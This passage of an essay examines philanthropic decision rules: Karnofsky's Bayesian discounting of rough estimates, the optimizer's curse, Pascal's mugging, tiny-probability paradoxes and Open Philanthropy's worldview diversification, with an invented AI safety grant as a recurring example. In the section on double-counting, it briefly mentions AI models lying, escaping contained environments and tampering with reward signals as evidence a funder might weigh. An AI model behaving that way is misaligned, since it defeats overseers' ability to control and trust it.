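In these examples the claim stays at 10 and only its error changes, but Karnofsky assumed that for very rough estimates the error grows with the claim. If a claim of size e has an error of e, its weight is 1/e² and the prior's weight is 1. The combined value is (e/e²) ÷ (1 + 1/e²), which simplifies to e/(e² + 1). This rises to a maximum of 0.5 at e = 1 and then falls. A claim of 10 ends up at about 0.1 and a claim of 100,000 at about 0.00001. The formula therefore makes the larger claim count for much less than the smaller one, whereas the informal rule only requires that it count for no more.

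GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* shows how more evidence raises the limit. If K independent estimates all equal e, each with an error of e, the limit is half the square root of K. The combined value can reach 1 with four such estimates and 5 with a hundred. Karnofsky concluded that when information is poor, a funder gains more from checking a charity in several ways than from refining one calculation.

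In the comments, the philosopher Toby Ord doubted that the error grows as fast as the claim, and suggested an error of half the claim or the square root of the claim instead. The choice greatly changes the combined values below.

| Assumed error | Claim of 1 | Claim of 10 | Claim of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 9.9 |
| Square root of the claim | 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.999 |
| Half the claim | 0.8 | 0.38 | 0.004 |
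| Equal to the claim | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.001 |

If the error is fixed, the combined value has no limit, so a large enough claim always wins. If the error grows with the square root of the claim, the combined value levels off just below 1. Only when the error is proportional to the claim do larger claims eventually count for less. Karnofsky defended proportional errors by arguing that a rough calculation has about the same chance of being worthless whatever number it produces. For example, if the error equals the claim, the chance that the charity is really no better than average is always 16%.

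Ron Noble, another commenter, objected that under this assumption, the more good a charity claims to do, the more harm it might do, so a charity that might be the best ever must also have a real chance of being the worst ever. If the error is as large as the claimed benefit, there is always about a 2% chance that the charity does at least as much harm as its supporters say it does good. Karnofsky replied that every model breaks down somewhere and that this one matched his reactions. If he had calculated that nets save a life for $0.0001, he would have looked for a mistake.

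### The same formula on a logarithmic scale

Carl Shulman argued in the same comments that a normal prior rules out things that have already happened. Vaccination in poor countries appears to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical life-saving charity in rich ones. Under a normal prior, the chance of finding a charity seven standard deviations above the mean is one in hundreds of billions, so a hoax would always be a more likely explanation. Shulman also used asteroid tracking to show that the prior leads to an absurd conclusion. Astronomers tracked 90% of the largest dangerous asteroids for a few million dollars a year, which was immensely cost-effective if humanity has a long future. So if no charity can be immensely cost-effective, humanity must be doomed, and we could know this by reasoning alone.

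Karnofsky accepted that lives saved do not follow a normal distribution, but said the analysis works equally well on their logarithm. On a logarithmic scale, errors are measured as factors. Suppose a typical charity has a value of 1 and the prior's standard deviation is a factor of ten. If a claim is also uncertain by a factor of ten, the formula gives the square root of the claim. A claim of 100 becomes 10, a million becomes 1,000, and a trillion becomes a million. The formula shrinks these claims a great deal but sets no cap, so anyone can get a larger result by making a larger claim.

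The cap returns only if the error factor grows with the claim, so that a claim of ten is uncertain by a factor of ten and a claim of a million by a factor of a million. The combined value then never exceeds about 3.2. This assumption seems reasonable for a stranger's boast, where the number is the least believable part, but much less so for the far future. A funder may have no idea whether a grant will affect the far future but still be fairly sure how many stars there are, and the discovery of more stars would not make the funder's guess about the grant any worse.

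Karnofsky thought most fat-tailed priors, in which extreme values are unusual but not vanishingly rare, would also give the same general result, as long as large impacts become rare faster than they grow. An impact ten times as large, for example, must be less than a tenth as likely. He said he had not proved this. In 2014 he added that his prior was about expected value, not eventual outcomes. Several of a naive investor's hundred investments may gain enormously even though each was a bad bet at the time. This partly answers the smallpox vaccination example, because the success of vaccination is clearest in hindsight. It answers the asteroid example less well, because the case for tracking asteroids was clear in advance.

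### Medians, means and the AI grant

An expected value is a mean, while a median is the value that a result is equally likely to fall above or below. In a fat-tailed distribution, a few extreme possibilities can pull the mean far above the median. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician, noticed that Karnofsky's worked example for the 2014 essay used medians but called them expected values. Karnofsky added a disclaimer and gave both medians and means in the comments on GiveWell's cluster thinking essay. One of his three models had a median of 22,545 and a mean of about 156 billion. Combining the three gave a median of 961 and a mean of 5,289. A far more optimistic and more uncertain model changed the combined figures only to 896 and 5,310, while a more robust one raised them to 6,569 and 11,674.

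The limit therefore held in that example, but it does not hold for every way of combining fat-tailed curves. Karnofsky also allowed a geometric mean of the curves, which suits perspectives that overlap heavily. Cotton-Barratt pointed out that combining a sensible estimate with a nearly flat, uninformative one in this way amounts to taking the square root of the sensible curve, which fattens its tail and can raise its mean without bound. Jacob Steinhardt, who had designed the example's distributions, agreed. A perspective that contains no information could then completely change the decision.

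The choice between medians and means also affects the invented AI grant. On the argument about future generations, the research is worth 400 million lives, compared with 1,000 for the malaria nets. Suppose the funder's prior is that a speculative grant of this size saves ten lives, with a standard deviation of a factor of ten. On a logarithmic scale, the formula then gives these values for the research:

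| Assumed error in the 400 million | Median lives saved | Mean lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 10 | 63,000 | 238,000 |
| Factor of 100 | 330 | 2,800 |
| Factor of 1,000 | 58 | 630 |

A funder who uses medians prefers the research if the error is a factor of 10, and the nets if it is a factor of 100. A funder who uses means still prefers the research at 100, but prefers the nets at 1,000. Each uᵢ is itself an untested intuition, because nobody has checked how wrong past arguments about future generations usually are. The formula can therefore be used to work out what follows from a person's doubts, but not to test whether those doubts are the right size.

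### The optimizer's curse

Another reason to shrink high estimates applies even when the estimates are unbiased. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, consider three options that are all really worth zero. An analyst estimates each one with a standard error of 1 and picks the option with the highest estimate. That estimate averages 0.85, so the analyst should expect to be disappointed by 0.85. Picking the highest estimate creates the bias, because an option is more likely to come first if random error has inflated its estimate. Smith and Winkler (2007) later corrected some of their other simulated figures, but the expected disappointment still shrank as the true values moved further apart.

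The curse is worse for uncertain options. Suppose the nets and the research would each actually save 1,000 lives, and the estimates have standard errors of 100 lives for the nets and 1,000 for the research. A funder who picks the option with the higher estimate will choose each about half the time. The estimate for the nets averages about 1,008 lives when the funder picks them, and the estimate for the research averages about 1,790 when the funder picks it, so almost all the disappointment comes from the research.

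Smith and Winkler propose setting a prior for the true values, describing how accurate the estimates are, and ranking the options by their adjusted values, which they call "disciplined skepticism". In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman recalls co-writing a similar article published a year after theirs. Both articles used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, with which an analyst can infer from a whole set of estimates how much the options really differ. This works well for a company with hundreds of comparable projects, but there is no comparable set of AI catastrophes to draw on.

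Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), by a former GiveWell analyst who had been in charge of its main cost-effectiveness models, makes this objection. It borrows the writer David Chapman's term "wrong-way reduction" for a supposed solution that needs something we do not have. The Bayesian remedy needs past estimates and measured results for the same kind of project, and these do not exist for most philanthropy. As an example, the analyst describes trying to put a probability on whole-brain emulation, the copying of a human brain into a computer. One in 10,000 seemed right, then one in 100, so the analyst settled on one in 1,000 as a compromise. Calculations that use such a number look far better grounded than the number is.

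Karnofsky had written that his prior came from intuition, which he trusted more than any formula he could write down. The analyst replied that anyone who really has a prior can draw it and do the calculation, even if the prior is poorly justified. If Karnofsky could not, he was using ordinary good judgment, and calling it Bayesian made it sound more rigorous than it was. I think the analyst is right about the formula, but the objection does little to weaken the case for cluster thinking as a practice, since the analyst also recommends using several models and favouring options that look good under many of them.

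Even where data exist, the estimate can depend heavily on the weights. *GiveWell's Change Our Mind contest, cost-effectiveness, and water quality interventions* (2023) discusses a proposal to replace a cap on the estimated benefits of clean water with a weighted average of direct and indirect evidence. Depending on the weights, the estimated benefits could be about 50% lower or 40% higher than in GiveWell's earlier analysis. For one programme, indirect evidence got three quarters of the weight because its variance was lower, and the estimate fell by about 20%. GiveWell mostly handles the optimizer's curse inside its models, by adjusting individual inputs, such as the effect of vitamin A supplements, towards what its staff find plausible (*How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*).

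### One perspective counted twice

The simple form of the formula assumes that the perspectives' errors are independent. Suppose a grant is worth 10 under one perspective and 0 under another, and both estimates have an error of 1. The combined value is 5. If someone restates the favourable perspective and enters it as a third, the combined value rises to 6.7, even though the restatement adds no information.

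Votes have the same weakness. In the earlier example, the nets beat the research by 6 to 3, and 2 of the research's points came from "observed behaviour of AI models". An advocate could split that perspective into lying, escaping from contained environments and tampering with reward signals, each with a weight of 2. The research would then win by 7 to 6. An opponent could reply by counting superforecasters and AI researchers as two kinds of expert opinion.

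Colin Rust supplied a correction in October 2014, which Karnofsky linked to from his essay. It replaces the list of uncertainties with a covariance matrix, a table that records each perspective's variance and how much each pair's errors vary together. If W is the inverse of that matrix, the combined value is the sum of all the terms Wᵢⱼeⱼ divided by the sum of all the Wᵢⱼ. In the example with three perspectives, a correlation of 0.9 between the two favourable ones gives a combined value of 5.1, close to the original 5, and a correlation of 0.5 gives 5.7.

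The correction solves the algebraic problem but requires more numbers that nobody can check. With five perspectives, a funder has to estimate ten pairwise correlations as well as five uncertainties. Small changes in these numbers can also have odd effects. Suppose two estimates of 10 and 12 have errors of 1 and 2 and a correlation of 0.9. The formula gives the less reliable estimate a negative weight, and the combined value is 8.9, lower than either estimate. Cotton-Barratt suggested the cruder method of giving a family of similar perspectives one share of the weight and dividing it among them. This requires no correlation estimates, but the funder still has to decide which perspectives belong to the same family.

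### Are the perspectives rivals?

Beckstead found a case in which the formula seems to give the wrong answer even with independent errors. One model puts an action's value at 1,000 with an error of 10, and another puts it at 10,000 with an error of 100. The formula gives about 1,089, which is almost impossible under either model. Cotton-Barratt thought that when two models with such small stated errors give such different estimates, one of them must be badly wrong.

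If exactly one model is right, we should multiply each model's estimate by the probability that the model is right and add the results. If the two models are equally likely to be right, this gives 5,500. Karnofsky agreed that this is the correct method for rival models, but said his perspectives are different ways of reasoning about the same thing and can all contain some truth. He also defended 1,089, because the first model's estimate is much less uncertain.

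The limit depends on whether the argument about future generations is treated as a rival theory or as one noisy measurement among several. If it is a rival theory with a 1% chance of being right, the research is worth at least 1% of 400 million lives, or 4 million, and easily beats the nets. If it is a measurement, as Karnofsky treats it, its large error can reduce its influence to almost nothing. I find it more natural to think of rival theories for questions such as whether future people count morally. Karnofsky's approach suits expert opinion and track records better, since these are indirect signs of how well a grant will do.

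### Pascal's mugging

Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment, shows what the limit is meant to prevent. A stranger demands ten dollars and threatens to use magic powers to harm an enormous number of people if refused. However unlikely the threat is, the stranger can name a number large enough that paying has the higher expected value. Under Karnofsky's formula, if the error is as large as the claim, naming a larger number weakens the threat. He thought this was correct, and that a threat to harm one person should carry more weight than a threat to harm a hundred.

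In the 2014 essay, Karnofsky describes how thoughtful people end up in a similar position. Someone is unsure whether a donation will save 10⁵⁰ lives and thinks it would be overconfident to give a probability below one in a million. Multiplying the two gives an expected 10⁴⁴ lives saved, so the person goes from confusion to near certainty that the donation is overwhelmingly valuable. Karnofsky's solution is to combine the estimate with a prior. If the estimate is vague enough to fit almost any value, it leaves even a modestly informative prior almost unchanged, so the person doesn't have to assign a minuscule probability.

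Work on AI risk differs from the mugging because a 5% chance of catastrophe is not tiny, although the chance that a particular grant prevents it may be. Karnofsky wrote that his argument did not rule out charities trying to prevent human extinction, because a funder can reduce its uncertainty by getting to know the people and the issues. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, asked him to add that it saw itself as working on a high-probability risk.

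Karnofsky also said he would happily pay a dollar for a reliable 10/N chance of saving N lives, even if N were astronomically large. He therefore objects to unreliable probabilities rather than small ones. This leaves his view vulnerable to a paradox in which every probability is known exactly.

### A chain of excellent bets

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person to whom God gives a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999. The next ticket is worth 100 years and works with probability 0.999², or about 0.998. Every swap multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1%, so each one looks like an excellent deal. After 50,000 swaps, the person holds a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that has less than one chance in 10²¹ of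 working, and dies that night.

There are only three ways to respond:

- Recklessness means that for any sure benefit, however good, and any probability, however tiny, some larger benefit at that probability is better.
- Timidity means that at some point a slight fall in probability outweighs any increase in the benefit, however large.
- Intransitivity means that B can be better than A, and C better than B, without C being better than A.

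The proof starts from any sure benefit. If timidity is false, a chain of improvements, each slightly less likely than the last, leads from that benefit down to any probability we choose. If betterness is also transitive, the end of the chain is better than the sure benefit, so recklessness follows.

Each version of cluster thinking responds differently to the devil's tickets. Under the formula, the tickets have precise expected values and almost no uncertainty, so the limit never applies and a person who follows the formula accepts every swap, which is reckless. A funder who scores options on a scale with a maximum, or puts an upper bound on value, is timid.

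Combining verdicts by vote can produce intransitive preferences. Neighbouring tickets look the same to experts and have the same track record, so the calculation decides and the better-paying ticket wins each time. But if the voter compares the last ticket with the first, every outside view favours the first. Such cycles can also arise without tiny probabilities. Suppose three equally weighted perspectives rank grants A, B and C. A calculation puts C first, then B, then A. Experts prefer B, then A, then C, and the record of similar projects favours A, then C, then B. By two votes to one, B beats A, C beats B and A beats C. The funder's choice then depends on the order in which it considers the grants. The averaging formula avoids these cycles because it gives each grant a single number.

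### What each way out costs

Beckstead and Thomas show that timidity, which seems the natural position for someone who wants a limit, conflicts with some very plausible judgments. Suppose a timid funder thinks a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives is at least as good as a 9.9% chance of saving any number. Changing the original gamble so that 99% of wins save 10,000 lives and the other 1% save 999 clearly improves it. Raising the larger number to 100,000 and lowering the smaller one to 998 improves it again. After a thousand such steps the smaller number is zero, leaving a 9.9% chance of saving a vast number of lives. Since each step was an improvement, this final gamble is better than the original, and the timid funder was wrong to rank it no higher.

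An upper bound on value also makes choices depend on irrelevant facts. If distant galaxies are already full of happy people, the universe may be so close to the bound that helping hundreds of millions of poor people here would add almost no value. If we instead ignore all probabilities below some threshold, a chance just under the threshold of creating 10⁸⁰ good lives would be no better than a chance just over it of creating one.

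Recklessness is no easier to accept. A reckless person prefers any chance of an infinite benefit, however small, to any finite benefit. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who are nearly certain that infinite value is impossible. They could build a utopia, but they devote almost all their resources to research into infinite value because they can never completely rule it out. Reckless people must also give up a basic principle of choice. They either value some gamble above every one of its possible results, or deny that one gamble is at least as good as another when it does at least as well in every case.

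A person who finds recklessness implausible may still be unable to avoid it. Beckstead and Thomas show that if someone gives a reckless moral theory any credence, however small, combines theories by expected utility, and respects every judgment on which the theories all agree, then their own preferences must be reckless too. This supports limiting the influence of any one theory, though dividing a budget between theories creates inconsistencies.

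### Replies to the paradox

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) that people don't have to solve the paradox to make good decisions. He says they can set formal decision theory aside when it leads to bad results, as they did for most of history. That may be enough for someone bargaining with the devil, but a funder considering AI risk needs to know where the theory stops working, because the invented grant already has only one chance in two million of preventing a catastrophe. If the funder can abandon the calculation whenever the answer is unwelcome, the calculation no longer guards against bias.

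Karnofsky's own, more modest reply is that cluster thinking and sequence thinking both approximate an ideal way of reasoning that nobody can carry out in full. He called his formula a way of clarifying his views, thought it "quite possible that the model is badly flawed", and told Cotton-Barratt that it was very poorly suited to making actual decisions. An approximation can give absurd results in extreme cases and still work well in ordinary ones. The paradox also counts against every alternative, including maximising expected value, so a contradiction in cluster thinking is not by itself a reason to abandon it.

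This defence would be stronger if somebody had shown that the approximation is good for these decisions. Forecasting research offers some support for combining judgments, but none for any particular uᵢ in an argument about human extinction. A funder can at least test how fragile a decision is by changing the assumed errors, merging perspectives that rely on the same evidence, and comparing the grants in a different order. If the nets win every time, the choice between versions of the rule matters little. In the invented case the nets do not always win, so a funder who rejects the research grant is relying on personal judgment about how uncertain the argument is.

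## Worldview diversification: dividing a budget between rival views

A funder who does not trust that judgment can avoid staking the whole budget on it. Karnofsky's *Worldview Diversification* (2016) explained why Open Philanthropy had chosen to divide its money between rival views. The method does not require equal shares, and Karnofsky did not say what the shares should be.

The beliefs that make up a worldview are often hard to separate. One person may think that future people matter as much as people alive today, and so favour work against global catastrophes. Another may agree about future people but doubt that anyone can predict effects so far ahead, and so favour charities whose results people can observe soon. They share the same values and disagree only about method, but would fund different causes.

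### The case for backing only one

Karnofsky began with the case against his own proposal. GiveWell estimated that its top charity, the Against Malaria Foundation, could prevent the loss of a year of human life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that corporate cage-free campaigns spared over 200 hens from cages per dollar. If each hen's life was 25% better for two years, a dollar bought the equivalent of 100 years of hen life, or one year for a cent.

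Someone who values a year of a hen's life as much as a year of a human's would conclude that the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar. Someone who values the human year 100 times as much would still find them 100 times as good, and someone who thinks hens do not matter would see no value in them. The two causes are equally good only if a human year is worth about 10,000 hen years. Karnofsky thought it unlikely that the true ratio was so close to that figure, so one cause is probably far better than the other. Even a 1% chance that hens count equally makes the campaigns 100 times as good in expectation.

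Investors diversify because losing everything would hurt them more than doubling their money would help. Karnofsky did not think philanthropists had the same reason. If all of a funder's grants fail, the funder has done no good, but it suffers nothing comparable to bankruptcy. Open Philanthropy aimed to maximise the expected good it did, even at a high risk of achieving nothing, so lower risk alone could not justify splitting its budget.

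### Why the worldviews may be close in value

The case for diversification depends on two conditions, deep uncertainty and diminishing returns. Karnofsky could imagine that more careful thought, even without new information, might one day convince him that any of several worldviews was the best guide to giving. He thought so partly because each worldview had intelligent critics who knew the arguments for it and still rejected it.

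Karnofsky contrasted this with people who would focus on the far future even if the arguments for doing so had a 99% chance of being wrong, because so much is at stake if they are right. He described his own uncertainty as "probably something along the lines of cluster thinking". Taking everything into account, including doubts about expected-value calculations, he tended to place the plausible worldviews "in the same ballpark of expected value".

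Treating the two causes as comparable is a large step, because on paper one looked 10,000 times as good as the other. It makes sense only if we limit how much such figures count. A reader who rejects cluster thinking has no reason to accept that the worldviews are close.

### Ten times the money, twice the good

Diminishing returns means each further dollar spent on a cause achieves less than the one before. Karnofsky thought tens of millions of dollars a year could probably fund the best opportunities in a field such as farm animal welfare or AI risk, help the field grow and attract other funders. He guessed that beyond that point, ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good. He made an exception for cash transfers to poor people, where he saw little sign of diminishing returns.

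If spending ten times as much always does twice as much good, the good done is proportional to spending raised to the power 0.301, because 10^0.301 is about 2. A tenth of a budget then does half as much good as the whole budget would. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and one is five times as good as each of the others. If spending the whole budget on one of the other nine does 1 unit of good, spending it all on the best worldview does 5. An equal split does 2.5 units through the best worldview and 0.5 through each of the other nine, for a total of 7. Open Philanthropy made the same comparison in a footnote and found the split 1.4 times as good.

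An unequal split does better still. The total is highest when moving a dollar between worldviews would not change it. If the best worldview gets a share x and each of the others gets y, this requires 5x^(−0.699) = y^(−0.699), so x/y = 5^(1/0.699) = 10. The best worldview should therefore get 10/19 of the money, about 53%, and each of the others about 5%, which raises the total to 7.8. The table repeats the calculation for other gaps between the best worldview and the rest.

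| How many times as good the best worldview is | Score if it gets everything | Score of an equal split | Score of the ideal split | Its share in the ideal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 5.5 | 5.6 | 23% |
| 5 | 5 | 7 | 7.8 | 53% |
| 10 | 10 | 9.5 | 12.2 | 75% |
| 100 | 100 | 54.5 | 100.9 | 98.8% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 504.5 | 1,000.3 | 99.95% |

Once the best worldview is more than nine times as good as the others, an equal split does worse than giving it the whole budget. If it is 1,000 times as good, a funder with $1 billion should leave only about $51,000 for each of the other nine, which might not pay one salary. Even these small shares are an artifact of the formula, which assumes that the first few dollars spent on any cause do an enormous amount of good. Karnofsky accepted the limitation, writing that the argument holds only for worldviews with reasonably similar expected value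 and that a difference of several orders of magnitude would probably outweigh diminishing returns.

Mistakes in the estimates can make splitting look much better, as Open Philanthropy showed by changing its example. Suppose the best worldview still looks five times as good as the others, but one unknown worldview among the ten is really worth 1,000 and another is worth nothing. An equal split is certain to include the valuable one and scores at least 504. Backing only the apparent best gives a one in ten chance of picking the valuable one and an expected score of 104. The split is nearly five times as good because the possible mistake adds about 100 to the expected value of every worldview. The others are then worth 100.8 each, almost as much as the apparent best. But adding 100 to each worldview makes no difference if one of them already looks millions of times better than the rest.

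The invented AI grant shows how heavily the ideal split depends on the gap between the two options. At a credence of 5%, the malaria nets save 1,000 lives and the AI safety research saves 400. If that ratio also held for a whole budget spent on one or the other, and returns diminished as above, the nets should get 79% of the money and the research 21%. If future generations count, the research saves 400 million lives, and the nets should get about $10 of a $1 billion budget.

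Ajeya Cotra, who studied how to divide the budget as a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, drew much the same conclusion in 80,000 Hours' *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be* (2021). She said that diminishing returns give a funder much more reason to spread money within a worldview than across worldviews. Someone focused on the far future may think AI is a bigger danger than engineered pandemics but still fund work on both, because the last dollar spent on AI would probably achieve less. But they would never move on to malaria nets if they think the future is 10 to 30 orders of magnitude larger than the present, because even a long shot at improving it would look better, and so would saving the money until an opportunity appears.

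### An agreement behind a veil of ignorance

In his next argument, which does not compare the value of different worldviews, Karnofsky asked readers to treat them as the views of different people, whose values no amount of learning would reconcile. These people negotiate before they know how much money each of them will have. The philosopher John Rawls had used a similar "veil of ignorance" to ask what rules people would choose for a society without knowing their own place in it. Karnofsky thought the negotiators might agree that anyone who ends up with vastly more money than the others will support everyone's most important causes, up to some point of diminishing returns.

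Suppose one of ten people, chosen at random, will receive a fortune. Each person would achieve two units of whatever they value by spending the whole fortune on their favourite cause, or one unit by spending a tenth of it. Without an agreement, the winner achieves two units and the other nine get nothing, so each person's expected gain is 0.2 units. If they agree to share the money equally, everyone gets one unit for certain. The winner loses half of what they could have achieved, the same 50% loss that Karnofsky mentioned, but before the draw each person's expected gain is five times what it would be without the agreement.

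Each person counts only the good done for their own cause, in their own units. Someone who thinks the future is worth a million times as much as the present accepts the agreement for the same reason as everyone else and gets no larger share. The veil can therefore support a wide split even when one worldview implies far higher stakes. The argument still requires diminishing returns. If ten times the money did ten times the good, everyone would expect the same amount of good with or without the agreement and would have no reason to make it.

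Nobody actually made this agreement, so a funder with firm values could ask why it should be binding. Karnofsky's argument better suits a funder who is unsure which of the ten people to side with. He called it only a rough outline of a principle, but he thought this kind of reasoning was generally a good guide when there is no solid way to compare options.

The funder also has to decide who takes part in the negotiation. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that Open Philanthropy leaves out people who believe charity begins at home, because it starts from the aim of helping others impartially. Adding or removing a participant changes everyone's share, and the veil of ignorance provides no rule for choosing participants.

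Her interviewer, Robert Wiblin, noticed that people who already have a share of the budget may not want anyone to reconsider how it is divided. On the curve above, an advocate whose cause gets a quarter of the budget would achieve only 52% more with all of it, but would lose everything if the share fell to zero. If further research could lead only to one of those two results, the advocate should oppose it unless the chance of getting the whole budget was above about 66%. Cotra agreed with the logic but found it a little strange, since it makes people afraid of careful thought that should lead to better conclusions.

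### Keeping options open

Working in several causes also makes it easier to change course. Karnofsky had recently changed his mind on three issues that affected how promising he found different causes, and he expected further changes. If some worldview looks much stronger in ten years, a funder that already has staff and contacts in the relevant causes can expand quickly. This gives a funder reason to establish itself in each cause, though not necessarily to spend much there. Karnofsky thought that having one full-time employee on a cause, with one to three colleagues who knew enough to give informed feedback, brought a huge benefit, and that adding more people would generally achieve much less.

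Karnofsky listed other practical benefits of diversification. A funder with varied experience can advise donors whose best guesses differ from its own, and can apply lessons from established fields to new ones. Outsiders find it easier to understand a funder's motives when some of its causes are familiar. Having many causes also makes the organisation a more interesting place to work, though he said this alone would not justify diversification.

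Diversification may also help a funder find out whether its judgment is good. Open Philanthropy made many grants that it expected to fail, in the hope that a few would succeed spectacularly, and it counted its work on AI risk among the long shots. If it backed only one such cause, it might achieve nothing despite excellent judgment, or succeed through luck. Suppose each of ten causes has an independent 10% chance of a great success. The chance of at least one success is then 65%, but the chance of none is still 35%, so ten failures would be only weak evidence of bad judgment. Karnofsky agreed that the benefit was limited, because there were few bets and they all relied on the same kind of reasoning.

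Most of these benefits require a large budget and a staff. Karnofsky did not recommend worldview diversification to someone giving $100, or even $100,000, a year. A donor on that scale will rarely give a cause enough to reach diminishing returns. He also did not recommend it to anyone who is highly confident that one cause is far better than the rest.

In 2016 Open Philanthropy had no formula for dividing its budget. It generally funded each cause until returns seemed to diminish strongly, or until the money would clearly do more good elsewhere. Where possible, staff compared grants with giving cash to poor people. They accepted "reasonably strong" grants in causes that seemed especially promising or neglected and looked for "very strong" ones in others. Karnofsky admitted that this was far from ideal, but it was workable because the organisation had enough money to fund every grant that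 met these standards.

### From three worldviews to a budget

By 2018 Open Philanthropy expected its giving to grow greatly, and it published a tentative plan for dividing the money between three worldviews. Long-termists judge grants mainly by their effect on the far future, and near-termists mainly by benefits within roughly the next fifty years. The plan divided near-termists into a human-centric group, who give animals no weight, and an animal-inclusive group, who generally give a chicken or a fish at least 1% of the moral weight of a human. It kept long-termists as one group because they would support much the same work whether or not they counted animals.

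Open Philanthropy rejected what it called the "default approach", in which a funder scores every grant in one unit and picks those with the highest scores. It doubted that worldviews share a common unit. It also thought the approach was circular, because many near-termists distrust speculative calculations about the far future, and the approach would use such a calculation to decide whether they were right to.

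Instead, Open Philanthropy planned to divide its capital into buckets, each of which staff would spend by the standards of one worldview. It had not settled on a definite process, but it expected the size of each bucket to depend on four considerations:

1. How much credence the worldview deserves.
2. How much value would be at stake if the worldview were correct.
3. What deals people with different worldviews would make with each other.
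4. What practical purposes require money of their own.

For the first of these, the plan suggested setting each share in proportion to the probability that a person would endorse the worldview after a long process of reflection. Nobody can carry out that process, so the probability is a judgment call. The second consideration can lead to a very different split. In the plan's example, worldview A has a credence of 80% and worldview B has 20%, but B's giving opportunities would be 1,000 times as good if B were correct. Splitting the money by credence gives B a fifth of it. Multiplying credence by value gives B 200 points and A 0.8, so the default approach would give B almost everything.

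Open Philanthropy expected to give high-stakes worldviews more money than their credence implied but less than the default approach would. The exact compromise matters as much as the credences do. Suppose a funder's credence is 40% in long-termism and 30% in each kind of near-termism, and the default approach would give everything to long-termism. Dividing by credence alone gives long-termists 40% of the budget. If the funder moves a quarter of the way towards the default approach, they get 55%, and if it moves halfway, they get 70%. The plan had no rule for choosing between these figures.

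### Deals and fairness agreements

The third consideration comes from imagining worldviews as people who can trade. Suppose a long-termist and a near-termist each control half of $100 million. The risk of a civilisation-ending disaster is equally likely to be high or low, and neither person yet knows which. Each million dollars the long-termist spends achieves ten units of what they value if the risk is high and one unit if it is low. Each million the near-termist spends achieves one unit of what they value in either case. With $50 million each, the long-termist can expect 275 units and the near-termist 50.

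They could agree that the long-termist will get $70 million if the risk is high and $20 million if it is low. The long-termist's expected total rises to 360 units and the near-termist's to 55, and they never have to compare their units. If ten times the money does only twice the good, both still gain, but the near-termist's gain shrinks to about half a percent.

Open Philanthropy's 2018 plan proposed something similar. Long-termist buckets would get extra money if the risk of permanent collapse over the next hundred years seemed to exceed some level, and near-termist buckets would get extra if it seemed to fall below another level. But a funder already knows something about these risks, so the plan suggested "fairness agreements", in which the funder carries out the deals people would have made before they had that information. If catastrophic risks prove larger than anyone could reasonably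 have expected beforehand, long-termist work gets more money even though nobody made the deal in time.

To apply such an agreement, a funder has to decide what people would have expected, and when. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that this difficulty made her reluctant to put much money into fairness agreements. Factory farms cause a horrifying amount of suffering, for example, but it is unclear whether someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution should have expected more or less than that. If the negotiation took place when large-scale philanthropy began, people concerned with global poverty might have asked for most of their money around the 1960s, when poverty was more extreme and donors could already reach the people affected, while people concerned with animals or human extinction might have asked for theirs now.

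The results are stranger if the starting point is even earlier, before anyone knew the size of the universe. A strict long-termist would then have traded away nearly all influence in small universes for more influence in the largest possible one. Our universe is enormous but could have been far larger, so this long-termist should now hand over almost all the money. Cotra was willing to take some money from long-termist work for this reason, but not almost all of it.

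Cotra preferred to start from what GiveWell and Open Philanthropy staff expected around 2010, when they were entering the field. If they were surprised by how cheaply they could help chickens, for example, animal welfare should get more money. Wiblin objected that the views of a few employees in 2010 seemed an arbitrary standard. Cotra accepted that the method was messy and suggested that perhaps a quarter of the money should depend on fairness agreements of all kinds.

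A funder can avoid having to reconstruct past expectations by making the deal now. Cotra suggested agreeing that long-termist work will get more money if AI risk turns out to be larger, or easier to reduce, than people currently believe. It would still be hard to tell whether that had happened. The earlier calculation with two forecasters showed that even a decade without catastrophe might barely change an observer's view of who was right.

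### Outlier opportunities

The 2018 plan also set out an "outlier opportunities" principle. Under this principle, a funder should take an opportunity to do an extraordinary amount of good by the standards of one plausible worldview if it means giving up only a modest, ordinary amount of good by the standards of another.

In the plan's example, a funder has $100 million to divide between campaigns for cage-free hens and GiveWell's top charities. The campaigns improve 1,000 years of chicken life per dollar, and the charities improve one year of human life per $500. If a chicken year is worth 0.5% of a human year, each dollar spent on the campaigns is worth five human years. This makes the campaigns 2,500 times as cost-effective as the charities, so the default approach is to give the campaigns the full $100 million.

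The funder then finds an unusual chance to improve 2 million years of human life for $1 million, such as a promising treatment for a rare disease. That is two human years per dollar, which is 1,000 times what the top charities achieve but only 40% of what the campaigns achieve. The default approach still rejects it, because taking $1 million from the campaigns would lose the equivalent of 5 million human years to gain 2 million. Under the outlier principle, the funder should pay for the treatment, because the campaigns would lose only 1% of their budget and people would gain something extraordinary.

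Open Philanthropy acknowledged that this conclusion rests on intuition. It also found the principle hard to apply, because almost any cause can look like an outlier at first. The first money spent on a neglected cause pays for staff, a search for opportunities and the best grants, all of which may be unusually valuable. A funder could therefore use the principle to justify a small programme in almost any cause.

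Cotra told 80,000 Hours that she saw outlier opportunities as a simple case of fairness agreements, in which funders use their past experience to judge what counts as surprising. Wiblin pointed out that this standard could reward people for having low expectations, because someone who thinks helping a single person is fantastically good will always appear to have found an extraordinary opportunity. Cotra agreed and said that a funder has to decide which worldviews deserve a place before asking how well each is doing by its own standards.

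### Set-asides and expected shares

Some of the money would go to work that might not be the best use of it under any of the three worldviews. Open Philanthropy expected to recommend at least $50 million a year each for scientific research and policy work, for at least five years or so. It wanted experience in both fields and believed it could attract first-rate scientific advisers and policy staff only if its programmes were substantial and varied.

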